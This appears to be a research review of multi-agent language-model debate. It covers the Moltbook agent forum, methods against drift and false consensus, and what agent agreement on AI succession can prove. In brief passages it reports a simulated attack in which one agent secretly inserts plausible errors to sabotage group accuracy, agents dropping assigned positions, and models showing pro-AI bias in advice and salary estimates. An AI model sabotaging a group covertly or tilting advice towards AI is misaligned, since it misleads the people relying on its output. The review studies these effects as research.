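Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. AI agents post, comment and vote there in topic communities called submolts, and people are only supposed to watch. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that the site claimed more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) reports that Meta bought the site on 10 March, with no visible change in the amount of posting.

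Zerhoudi and colleagues describe how agents take part in Moltbook. An owner runs an agent with OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps it working continuously on the owner's computer, and installs an add-on for Moltbook. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The owner can also shape the agent through a personality file.

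Far fewer agents were active than had signed up. Li and colleagues found 38,830 accounts that had posted by 8 February. Price and colleagues found 15,083 that had posted or commented by the same date, but they collected only about 20,000 posts, compared with Li and colleagues' 290,000. The other figures from Price and colleagues therefore also describe a small part of the forum.

### Stable on average, varied from post to post

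Li and colleagues asked whether the forum was becoming more uniform during its first twelve days. They looked first at word turnover, using every phrase of one to five words that appeared at least twice. A phrase counts as in use from the day it first appears to the day it last appears. They calculated two rates for each day:

- birth rate = phrases that first appeared today / phrases in use today
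- death rate = phrases that last appeared yesterday / phrases in use yesterday

The birth rate fell steeply after the opening days and then levelled off above zero, and the death rate also settled into a steady range. Both rates should have approached zero if the agents had been settling into a fixed vocabulary.

This is the weakest of the three measures. In a short record, the death rate is too high towards the end, because a phrase that would have returned a week after the record ends is counted as dead. New five-word phrases also appear in any large body of text, even when every author uses the same template with different details. Ko and Geiping's debaters changed topics while their wording became more uniform, and a count of new phrases could make that look like variety.

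The second measure was semantic spread. Li and colleagues turned each post into an embedding and averaged each day's embeddings to get a daily centre. After the first few days, the centres were almost identical from one day to the next, with similarities close to 1, while individual posts from different days remained quite unlike each other. The two results are less at odds than they look. If every embedding has length 1, then

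average similarity between posts = similarity between centres × length of centre 1 × length of centre 2

The lengths of the centres measure how tightly posts cluster, since posts that point in many directions average out to a short vector. A near-perfect match between centres therefore means that the mixture of posts was the same each day, and the low similarity between posts means that it was broad. But the mixture could still have contained few distinct posts. A forum made up of ten unrelated posts, each copied thousands of times every day, would have perfectly matching centres and an average similarity between posts of only 0.1.

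The third measure, cluster tightening, would detect such a forum. For each post, Li and colleagues found the ten most similar posts from the same day and averaged their similarity to it, so the score would be 1 if all the posts were copies. The scores rose for about three days, after which their distribution barely changed. The early rise may reflect growth, because a post is more likely to have close neighbours when there are more posts. The later stability is good evidence that the forum was not becoming steadily more uniform. It doesn't show how uniform the forum already was, and the researchers had removed the most uniform material, posts that appeared more than 1,000 times without variation.

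### Agents that did not change

Li and colleagues also followed individual agents with at least ten posts. The topics of an agent's earlier and later posts differed only modestly. The changes had no common direction, and agents were as likely to move away from the forum's centre as towards it.

Votes did not seem to affect the agents either. The researchers divided each agent's posts into batches of ten and checked whether the next batch resembled the high-scoring posts more than the low-scoring ones. It did not, and shuffling the scores gave the same result. After an agent commented on a post, its next 20 posts did not shift toward that post any more than toward posts it had not commented on. Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received any comment, and only one received valid recommendations.

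Li and colleagues describe this as interaction without influence. The result is convincing for topics, but the test of whether agents adapt to votes was weak because agents received little feedback and may not have read it. In the larger collection that Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed, 53.9% of posts had no upvotes, and the platform's checklist did not tell agents to look at responses to their own posts until about 1 March.

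*The Moltbook Files* (2026), by contrast, describes agreeable posts rising in the rankings and agents drifting further towards seeking approval. Both accounts may be right, since tone can change without altering the subjects or phrases that Li and colleagues measured.

### Did the agents answer one another?

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March. They compared the way agents used the forum with figures from earlier research on people:

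| | Moltbook | Human platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who comment in their own threads | 8.6% | roughly 30–40% (Reddit) |
| Links between accounts that run both ways | 3.3% | 22% (Twitter), 30–60% (Reddit) |
| Downvotes as a share of votes on posts | 0.6% | 10–20% (Reddit) |

Nearly 60% of posts received no comment. When a post did receive comments, the first usually arrived within a minute. In 85.6% of threads, nobody replied to any comment. That percentage is probably too high because the data collection missed some nested replies, but the other studies also found that interaction was mostly one-way. Price and colleagues found that about 1% of links ran both ways. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, mapped 17,417 agents on 2 February and found that a tenth of them received almost half of all replies.

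When agents did reply, they seldom disagreed. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a model trained on human debates to classify how each comment related to what it answered. The model labeled 64.6% of comments as having no argumentative connection, 34.2% as support, 1.3% as rephrasing and 0.01% as conflict. Rephrasing and unrelated remarks became more common as the few longer conversations went on. This pattern resembles the late stages of the paired debates, though the classifier may misread text written by agents.

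Most agents did not stay long enough to influence each other. Of those with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had been silent for more than two days when data collection ended. Moltbook had a huge number of messages but very little conversation, so it was not a test of whether agents stay diverse in long debates.

### How far people steered the agents

Hou and Ji call Moltbook a hybrid human–AI system because people wrote the agents' prompts and objectives. There are signs that people were involved in other ways too. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* reports slightly more activity between 05:00 and 14:00 UTC, which probably reflects the hours when owners start their agents. Price and colleagues cite press reports that Moltbook had weak or no checks on whether a person was operating an account, and they conclude that researchers can't tell from public records whether an agent acted on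 its own initiative or on its owner's prompting.

Moltbook steered all its agents at once through its instruction files. Zerhoudi and colleagues found archived copies of these files and compared activity before and after six changes. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. After it added a checklist instructing agents not to post "just because it's been a while", daily posts fell by 48%. Every example in the instructions posted to the "general" community, and 63% of all posts ended up there, although many of those were automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens.

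Software-enforced limits have an obvious effect, but the evidence on the other instructions is mixed. Every agent received each new file at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and daily posts had more than doubled the week before the 48% drop. Zerhoudi and colleagues also argue that agents ignore general advice and follow explicit steps, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8% when the checklist gained an instruction for agents to upvote comments they liked.

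Some traits persisted through all six changes, including the flattering tone and the way agents described themselves. About 62% of agents presented themselves as being about AI or technology, and 18% as helpers or assistants. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these traits to the underlying language models. They include uniform vocabulary among these traits, but acknowledge that they judged it by reading and did not measure it.

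### Where the variety came from

The variety among agents most likely comes from their owners. Moltbook verifies owners through their accounts on the social network X, and almost every account controlled exactly one agent, so the forum had about as many sets of instructions as agents. A fixed personality file would produce an agent that keeps to its own subjects whatever others write. According to earlier research summarized in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the personality file shapes an agent's behaviour far more than social feedback does.

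Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents' descriptions of themselves shared only 1.9% of their vocabulary with their owners' profiles on X, and concluded that agents rarely inherit their owners' identities. This is weak evidence about the effect of owners' instructions, because 71% of the profiles had no text and the profiles are not the prompts that owners give their agents. A direct test would require each agent's personality file and the name of its model, and researchers generally have neither. Differences between models may therefore also account for some of the variety among agents.

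Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) studied a longer period in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* and found less variety. Their data run from the launch to 31 July 2026 and include 3.25 million posts, 17.7 million comments and 183,565 active accounts. They compared these data with an equal period on Reddit in 2008, just after it let users create communities. They represented each post by its title and measured the distances from posts to their community's centre, between the centres of different communities, and from each centre to the community's name.

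Moltbook's communities were more uniform inside and less distinct from one another than Reddit's, and their content drifted further from their names over time. This is consistent with the results of Li and colleagues, who compared Moltbook with itself over twelve days, because a forum's variety can stay steady and still be lower than a human forum's.

Zerhoudi and colleagues' results seem harder to reconcile with this. They sorted posts into 13 topics and found that 92.5% of the communities they analysed mixed nearly all of them. Communities could each mix many topics and still resemble one another if agents wrote about every topic from the same point of view. AI and technology was the most common topic in 79.7% of the communities, including those named "philosophy" and "security". Posts about an agent's memory, safety or purpose could fall under several topics and still have similar embeddings.

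### Conditions for convergence

The naming game and Moltbook differ in nearly everything that might affect convergence:

| | Naming game | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Each agent sees its partner's choice and scores by matching it | Mostly one-way comments |
| Memory | The last five interactions, always in the context | No shared memory |
| Model | One per population | Mostly unknown |
| Outside input | None after the start | Owners' instructions, Moltbook's checklist |
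| Outcome | Agreement on one letter | Varied posts, with similar tone and self-descriptions |

The comparison can't show how much each difference contributed, but the experiments within each setting provide some evidence. Size seems to matter least. In the naming game, 200 agents reached agreement about as fast as 24, while Moltbook's tens of thousands of agents did not reach it. Agents can converge through influence only if what one writes changes what another does later, which requires both exchange and some form of memory. Li and colleagues say Moltbook's agents had individual memory, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say that nothing persisted between sessions. If Zerhoudi and colleagues are right, reading a comment could hardly have affected an agent's later posts.

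Agents that run on the same model can behave alike without influencing each other. Copies of Claude Opus 5 converged on vehicle subsidies whether or not they could communicate. The uniform self-descriptions on Moltbook may have a similar cause, if many of the agents there ran on the same few models. In the naming game, the model also determined which letter was likely to win.

Outside input can preserve or reduce the variety of posts, depending on whether it differs between agents. Separate instructions from thousands of owners probably kept the subjects of posts varied, while a single checklist sent to every agent concentrated the posts in one community.

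A long simulated debate is much closer to the naming game than to Moltbook. Its agents all read every message and share the transcript as memory, in a uniform panel they all run on the same model, and no outside input arrives after the opening question. The variety on Moltbook therefore gives little reason to expect that a debate among many agents will stay varied.

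## Methods for reducing drift and false consensus

To keep agents from drifting or agreeing too soon, designers of long debates can mix models, control what the agents see, train them differently, tell one of them to disagree, or end the debate early. These methods aim both to keep positions apart until an argument settles the matter and to get the answer right, and these aims can conflict. For example, telling one agent to object preserves some variety but may not make the group more accurate, and a group loses its variety for a good reason when all its members switch to the correct answer.

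### Mixed panels

Mixed panels keep some of the stylistic differences between models, and in the climate debates their positions stayed further apart than those of same-model pairs. The effect on accuracy is less clear. Debate made some of Wynn and colleagues' mixed groups more accurate, but the strongest model in those groups did better alone. The benefit also depends on how often the models make different mistakes.

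Pairing two different models doesn't always prevent drift. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?*, a post on the forum LessWrong from autumn 2025, includes a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. They began with the nature of language models and moved on to "cosmic comedy". Each kept extending the other's metaphors, and by the end of about 20 messages they were exchanging elaborate farewells.

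### Varied opening answers and stated confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve both the answers a debate starts with and the way agents weigh them. They built on a simple mathematical model of debate by Choi and colleagues, in which each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. The probability that an agent gives a particular answer is that answer's share of the agent's total count. After each round, the agent adds one count for every answer the group gave.

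Suppose five agents each have a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one. On average, three of their five answers will be right, so the counts become 6 and 4 and the chance of a right answer is still 60%. A single debate may raise or lower that chance, but on average debate doesn't make the agents more accurate.

Weighting answers by the agents' confidence can change the chance of a right answer. If the three right answers have a confidence of 0.8 and the two wrong ones 0.5, the counts become 5.4 and 3.0, and the chance of a right answer rises to 64%. If the confidences are reversed, it falls to 56%. The method therefore works only if confident agents are right more often, and language models tend to be overconfident.

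Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to report calibrated confidence. The agents stated a confidence from 0 to 10 with every answer. The reward was proportional to log *w* for a right answer and log(1 − *w*) for a wrong one, where *w* is the stated confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1. Under this rule, an agent that is right 70% of the time does best by reporting 7 out of 10. They also rewarded right answers, which taught the agents to use each other's confidence.

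To vary the opening answers, the researchers sampled ten instead of five and kept a set of five that contained as many different answers as possible. The share of questions with at least one correct opening answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B.

They tested panels of five copies over five rounds. The table averages the reported accuracy, in percent, over six question-answering benchmarks.

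| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Debate with varied openings | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Varied openings and trained confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Varied openings, similar training without confidence | 74.0 | 70.0 |

The full method beat a majority vote by about two points. The last row suggests that stating confidence added one or two points beyond the gain from the other training.

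Varied openings also show how the two aims can conflict. Suppose six of the ten sampled answers to a sum are 42 and the other four are different wrong numbers. A vote would choose 42. The selection rule keeps one 42 and all four wrong numbers, so it loses the fact that six independent attempts agreed, and the agents have to recognize the right answer on its merits. They can often do that with a sum, but on the broad exam benchmark MMLU, debate with varied openings did worse than a majority vote for both models (74.3% against 76.4% for Qwen, 68.7% against 71.1% for Llama).

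The training also requires questions with known answers. A model could still state its confidence in a debate about AI succession, but nobody could check whether the claims it rated 7 out of 10 were right 70% of the time. An agent that sounds confident and persuasive might sway the others whether or not it was right.

### Training that penalizes disagreement

Developers could in principle reward agents for useful disagreement. Despite their title, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Variance*, did the opposite. They first found that debates ending in a wrong answer contained more disagreement and more changes of mind. On school mathematics problems, their overall measure of uncertainty averaged 0.67 for failed debates and 0.09 for successful ones. They then trained agents with a reward that had four parts:

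- **Stability:** higher when agents rarely changed their answers between rounds.
- **Agreement:** higher when few pairs of agents disagreed, averaged over all rounds, so early agreement earned more than late agreement.
- **Confidence of the group:** higher when the final answers were uniform and removing one agent would not change the result.
- **Correctness:** 1 if the majority's final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

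The tests used five open models, including Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 8B and Phi-4. With five agents and five rounds, training raised accuracy from 68.4% to 92.3% on school mathematics, from 71.8% to 88.7% on questions about popular misconceptions, and from 75.4% to 91.5% on everyday knowledge. The average share of pairs that disagreed fell from 17% to 4% on the mathematics problems and fell similarly on the other tests.

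These gains may be partly due to a weak starting point. Zhu and colleagues' five copies of Qwen2.5 7B scored 84.7% on the same mathematics benchmark after ordinary debate, well above the 68.4% that Tang and colleagues started from, although details of the two set-ups differ. When Tang and colleagues removed the penalties one at a time, the score fell by between 3 and 8 points each time. These tests don't measure how much the reward for correctness would have improved the score without any of the penalties.

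Correctness is the only part of this reward that depends on the truth. A group whose agents all start with the same answer and never change it gets full marks on the other three parts, even if the answer is wrong. On a moral question with no answer key, only those three parts would remain, and the training would teach the agents to agree immediately.

### Sealed first drafts and limited exchange

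In most debate designs, agents already answer once before reading each other's answers. Saving these first answers and publishing them beside the final ones takes almost no extra work, and it preserves a record of disagreement without affecting the debate. In Shu's code-judging experiment, the first votes would have shown splits that were not visible in the unanimous final votes.

Merely describing a debate in the prompt changed many of Gemini 2.0 Flash's verdicts on disputes posted on Reddit. Designers who collect independent drafts before a debate should therefore ask for them with an ordinary question that doesn't mention a discussion.

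Limiting exchange during the debate has had mixed results. Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents conformed almost as often with two peers as with nine. In Li and colleagues' experiments, fewer groups converged on a wrong answer when agents revised privately instead of debating, but more groups ended in a tie, which lowered their scores. On a question without a known answer, a tie may be the most accurate reflection of the agents' views, so private revision could be more useful there than these scores suggest.

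### Assigned dissent

A designer can also tell one agent to oppose the others. The fact that this agent objects is informative only if it would have stayed silent when it found nothing wrong. Suppose the odds are 3 to 1 that a group's answer is right, and a sincere critic objects to 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. An objection from this critic lowers the odds to even. An agent told to object every time objects equally often to right and wrong answers, so the fact that it objected leaves the odds at 3 to 1. Its argument can still help, but only if the other agents can judge it.

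One member's bad arguments can make a group less accurate. When Tang and colleagues simulated an attack in which one of five agents secretly introduced plausible errors, the accuracy of ordinary debate fell by 12 to 14 points on all three benchmarks. An openly assigned dissenter should do less harm, because the others can allow for its role and it will be on the right side whenever the majority is wrong. But if the majority is right 70% of the time, a permanent dissenter argues against the right answer in 70% of debates.

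Assigned dissent doesn't always last. GPT-6 Luna agents gave up their assigned sides on climate change, and so did many of the committed Claude Opus 5 agents on vehicle subsidies. Telling agents to focus on convincing their opponents left more of the Reddit debates unresolved, but those debates had no answer key, so there was no way to check whether the extra disagreement was justified.

### Fresh contexts and summaries

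Agents pick up the pattern of the conversation from their context, so a program could periodically replace the context with a summary. In the one-number model with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, a trait such as warmth approaches 1 in an uninterrupted conversation. If the program clears the context completely every five turns, the trait never gets above 0.41. If the summary carries over half of the trait, the trait peaks at about 0.58. A summary written by one of the agents is likely to keep some of their tone and shared assumptions, so a neutral summarizer or a plain list of claims and objections should work better.

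Experiments offer only indirect evidence that replacing agents' context with a summary reduces drift or false consensus. Reminding agents of their goals reduced drift modestly in short conversations. In the naming game, though, agents that remembered only their last five interactions still converged on one letter, because five were enough to pass the convention on. Clearing the context also loses any objection that the summary leaves out, and a summarizer is most likely to drop an objection that only one agent raised.

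### Stopping rules

Li and colleagues replayed saved debates to estimate the effects of various rules. Stopping every debate at the opening vote lowered overall accuracy, even though most lost majorities are lost in the first round. Stopping there would be as good as continuing only if losing a right answer were 3.2 times as bad as failing to correct a wrong one.

The researchers then looked for a way to stop only the risky debates. Before the debates, they asked each model its questions again with counterarguments of four strengths, presented either alone or as the view of two other agents, and recorded how often the model changed its answer. Model families that changed their answers more often also lost more correct majorities in debate (a rank correlation of 0.89 across seven families), but a family's opening accuracy predicted these losses nearly as well. The researchers built a stopping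 rule from the answer-change scores, but when they tuned it for the best net result, it never stopped a debate.

A rule that waited for one round of debate, then went back to the opening answer if the majority had changed, did a little better. On 1,255 debates it prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections, a gain of 1.4 percentage points. However, the sample had unusually many collapses, and all 74 that the rule prevented came from four settings. In the other settings it only lost seven corrections. An early change of majority can be the start of a correction or a collapse, and it is impossible to tell which without an answer key.

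Without an answer key, a designer might end the debate when the agents agree, as the Reddit debates did, but that accepts a premature consensus as soon as it forms. Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 leave its conversations, which ended them before most of the spiritual language appeared. This is an easy way to avoid the late stages of drift, but it doesn't show whether the agents have finished the argument.

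The experiments that measured whether a remedy improved accuracy all used questions with known answers and debates of five rounds or fewer. Tests of assigned sides ran for up to 20 rounds, but no agent wrote more than about 20 messages. None of the remedies has been shown to work over hundreds of rounds. The evidence on open-ended conversations comes mostly from informal trials, including one in which a model seemed to interrupt its own drift.

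### Claude Sonnet 4.5's interruptions

The LessWrong post describes a conversation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were told that they were talking to another AI system and could discuss anything. For seven messages they discussed being language models and pointed out each other's verbal habits. In the eighth, one remarked that the exchange had become "almost too comfortable" and proposed writing a story instead. They wrote about two minds trapped in a dying communication protocol, thanked each other, and finished with messages containing only a dot.

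The writer regenerated the eighth message twice with extended reasoning on, which lets the model write out its thinking before it replies. Both times the agents turned to a shared piece of fiction. With extended reasoning off, they did so in two of three attempts, but several messages later. In the third, the agents dared each other to make ever stronger claims and finally declared that they had been conscious together. The writer thought that reasoning strengthened the tendency, which is plausible, but so few runs can't establish it.

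In the comments, a reader suggested replacing one of the agents with another model. The writer did so, starting each time from the same first seven messages:

| Agents from the eighth message | What happened |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi announced that it would break the pattern. They played word games with ever tighter rules and ended up exchanging single palindromes. |
| Two copies of Kimi K2 | The style changed sharply, and they settled into long poems about silence. |
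| GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o carried on as before. Sonnet proposed a change three messages later, and they invented an archive of half-formed intentions. |
| Two copies of GPT-4o | They made no change, and every message ended with nearly the same invitation to continue. |

The writer suggested three possible causes. The first was that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 against sycophancy, and the model might have treated repeated mutual approval as sycophantic. But its written reasoning mentioned only wanting to explore something else, and its proposals were friendly, without pushback. The second was better storytelling, though Anthropic had not advertised any such improvement. The third, which the writer found most intriguing, was that training on long programming tasks teaches a model to abandon an approach that isn't working, and this may have generalized into a preference for variety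 in conversation.

The swaps suggest that the conversation itself was part of the cause. The agents had spent several messages catching each other's habits and trying to break them, so proposing to break the larger pattern was a natural next step, and Kimi took that step too. The two GPT-4o agents read the same text and didn't, so the model also matters. Most of these trials share the same seven messages, so they aren't independent evidence. A new conversation between two copies of Sonnet 4.5 is more informative. The agents tried to name a word simultaneously, realized they couldn't, changed the subject and ended the conversation when they stopped making progress.

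If training did produce this habit, it seems to have replaced one attractor with another. The interrupted conversations still ended in gratitude, near-empty messages or palindromes. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* classified Sonnet 4.5's dialogues as spiritual or symbolic by their halfway point. Later Claude models stopped ending in spiritual bliss, but they exchanged single emoji or discussed why they could not stop. This evidence is only suggestive, because successive releases differ in many ways and nobody has published a comparison of the same model before and after training against a particular attractor.

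Sonnet's interruptions also changed the subject without producing disagreement, since the other copy accepted the new project at once. In a debate on AI succession, the same move would make the transcript more varied but take the agents away from the question. To help, an interruption would have to raise an objection the agents had not considered, and the others would have to answer it. Claude Haiku came closer when it asked Gemini whether they had tested their consensus, but Gemini responded by praising the question.

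## What agreement among simulated debaters can show about AI succession

A designer might take all these precautions, run a long debate on whether AI systems should succeed humanity, and find that the agents agree. The verdict can't be checked against a known answer, so the agreement has to serve as evidence for it. How strong that evidence is depends on how often such agents would also agree on a wrong verdict.

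### The case for trusting convergence

Bentham's Bulldog expects models that are getting at the truth to agree, and suggests that philosophical ability may come with general intelligence. Evolution gave people a general ability to reason, which also works on philosophy even though they were not selected for getting philosophical questions right. AIs that reason well may acquire the same ability, and if so, several of them should arrive at the same answers.

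Agreement among debaters is the strongest evidence that they are right when a question has many possible wrong answers, because mistaken debaters would then give different ones. "Should AI systems succeed humanity?" has only one wrong answer if the choice is yes or no, so mistaken debaters can easily agree on it.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces the idea that more debaters give more certainty back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters decide independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With 1,001 independent voters, the majority would almost certainly be right if each voter were right 60% of the time, and almost certainly wrong if each were right 40% of the time. Nobody knows whether a language model is more likely to be right or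 wrong about AI succession.

Bentham's Bulldog also gives two reasons for caution. Careful reflection might only make a thinker's beliefs consistent, so AIs that start from the wrong moral intuitions could remove every contradiction and still be wrong. And philosophers are far from agreeing on the hardest questions, so AIs that are only somewhat better than the best philosophers probably wouldn't agree on them either. It would therefore be surprising if good reasoning led present models to agree quickly on a question as contested as succession.

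### What one agreement is worth

Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Let V be the claim that a verdict is true, and C the event that debates converge on that verdict. Then

P(V | C) = P(C | V)·P(V) / [P(C | V)·P(V) + P(C | not V)·P(not V)]

Suppose V has a 50% probability before the debates. The table compares debates whose verdicts depend on the truth with debates that an attractor pulls towards the same verdict whether or not it is true.

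| | Converge if V is true | Converge if V is false | P(V) after convergence | P(V) after no convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debates that respond to the truth | 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| Debates with an attractor | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |

A successful debate looks the same in both rows, but in the second it gives the observer almost no evidence about V. Repeating the debate doesn't help. If the attractor produced convergence 95% of the time whether V was true or false, a million debates would leave the probability of V at 50%.

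When there is an attractor, a debate that fails to reach it is more informative than one that does. In the second row, failure to converge halves the probability of V, while convergence raises it by only three percentage points. A group of models that leaned towards succession but ended up against it would therefore be more informative than one that ended up in favour.

The 95% is also high for a hard question. Suppose debaters who reasoned well would agree on succession only 20% of the time, while an attractor would produce agreement 85% of the time. If an observer initially thinks good reasoning and an attractor are equally likely, seeing agreement should lower their probability of good reasoning to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.85), or 19%.

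No one can measure these rates for succession, but an experiment on a logic puzzle shows how much the value of agreement can change while the amount of agreement stays the same. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) uses the Wason selection task. In its classic form, participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The right choice is the vowel and the odd number, and most people get it wrong. Shao replayed 100 human group discussions with agents built from DeepSeek V4 Flash, giving each agent one participant's answer from before the discussion.

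With the model's reasoning mode on, 96% of the agent groups ended in full agreement, and the agreed answer was right in 84% of all groups and wrong in 12%. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle, keeping the same logic. Full agreement rose to 98.7%, but 24.7% of groups agreed on the right answer and 74.0% on a wrong one. The share of unanimous answers that were right fell from seven in eight to one in four. The reworded rule was less natural, which may have made the puzzle harder, but the rate of agreement alone was not enough to detect the drop in accuracy.

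### Counting independent voices

A designer might hope to make up for weak evidence by adding agents. Whether that works depends on how correlated their errors are. Suppose *n* agents make errors with the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is σ²·[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. For *m* independent agents it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voices that the group is worth:

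m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ = 0.5, then 1,000 agents count as 1,000/500.5, or about 2. A million agents also count as about 2, because *m* cannot exceed 1/ρ. Even at ρ = 0.1, the thousand agents count as only about 10. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula gives a direct ratio of variances for raw errors only when all the agents' errors have the same variance. The formula measures lost information and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

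Several studies have measured ρ on questions with known answers, using models that voted without talking to each other. Kohli had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, made by combining models with different prompts, to check labels for online shopping data. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had models choose the better of two replies to a prompt.

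| Panel | Published | Mean correlation of errors | Effective number of voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | May 2026 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt | July 2026 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | September 2026 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | September 2026 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | September 2026 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

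In Kohli's experiment, the nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent voters of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The right answer was defined as the majority view of 100 human annotators, so some of the models' errors may be cases where they read a sentence differently from most people. The annotators' errors were also correlated, but less so. On the three datasets, the same formula rated human groups as equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters and the models as equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5.

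Better models still make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with four answer options, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. The more accurate the two models were, the more often their errors coincided, even when they had different developers and architectures. Hossain and colleagues also found correlated errors in much newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. The errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of leading models from one company.

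These results suggest that it is hard to gain independence by adding models from more developers. Pairs of one leading and one small open model had nearly independent errors, with a correlation of 0.07, but adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones mostly added weak voters. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best models alone. Similarly, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A correlated panel can still be useful, as in *SynthAVE*, where the panel of 21 judges beat every individual judge, but its usefulness does not grow in proportion to its size.

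*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) distinguishes weakly correlated errors from a mere spread of estimates. Assigning ten agents ten different opinions produces spread, but the agents may still make the same mistakes when they weigh an argument. Debate then removes any independence they had, so the number of agents who agree can count as evidence only in their opening answers.

An average correlation also hides differences between questions. Models that make independent errors about chemistry may all share the same assumption about the value of human life.

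### Similar answers to open questions

Researchers can't count errors on open-ended questions, so they measure how similar the answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. The study tested more than 70 models and reports 25 in detail. The average embedding similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 71% to 82%. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success. The paper warns that groups of different models may not provide real diversity when their training overlaps.

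Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this measure exaggerates the effect. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so their embeddings are close even if their ideas differ. In their comparison, answers that expressed different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the low end of the range for answers from different models. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed the threshold of 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues used as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some effect remained. Neither study had a matched set of human answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

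Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and recorded what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. A sculptor, a pickpocket and a weaver each appeared in 14% to 18%, and the rest were rarer. If models treat arguments about succession the same way, most opening statements would contain the same favourite argument and a few would contain something else. A vote or a long discussion would tend to lose the rare arguments. Changing the prompt made the metaphors more varied, so a designer could recover some of the rare arguments before the debate starts.

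### When the debate is about the debaters

No published study appears to have run a long debate among language models on AI succession. The closest is Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, a short poll on the website of a company that sells AI software. Six models voted on how likely artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) is to succeed humanity. All six chose the option that no reasonable prediction was possible. The poll was about what will happen, not what should happen, and one vote from each model doesn't show where the models would end up after a hundred rounds of debate.

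There is more evidence on how models judge AI in general. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for five recommendations on what to study, where to work, what to invest in or what kind of company to start. Something related to AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first. There is no correct rate to compare this with, so they also asked for salary estimates, which they could check against real salaries. They gave the models pairs of matched jobs, one in AI and one not, then switched the titles and kept every other detail the same. An AI title raised the estimate by about 10%, while the real salaries of the AI jobs were only 2.7% higher. All 11 models overestimated pay in AI jobs by more than pay in the matched jobs.

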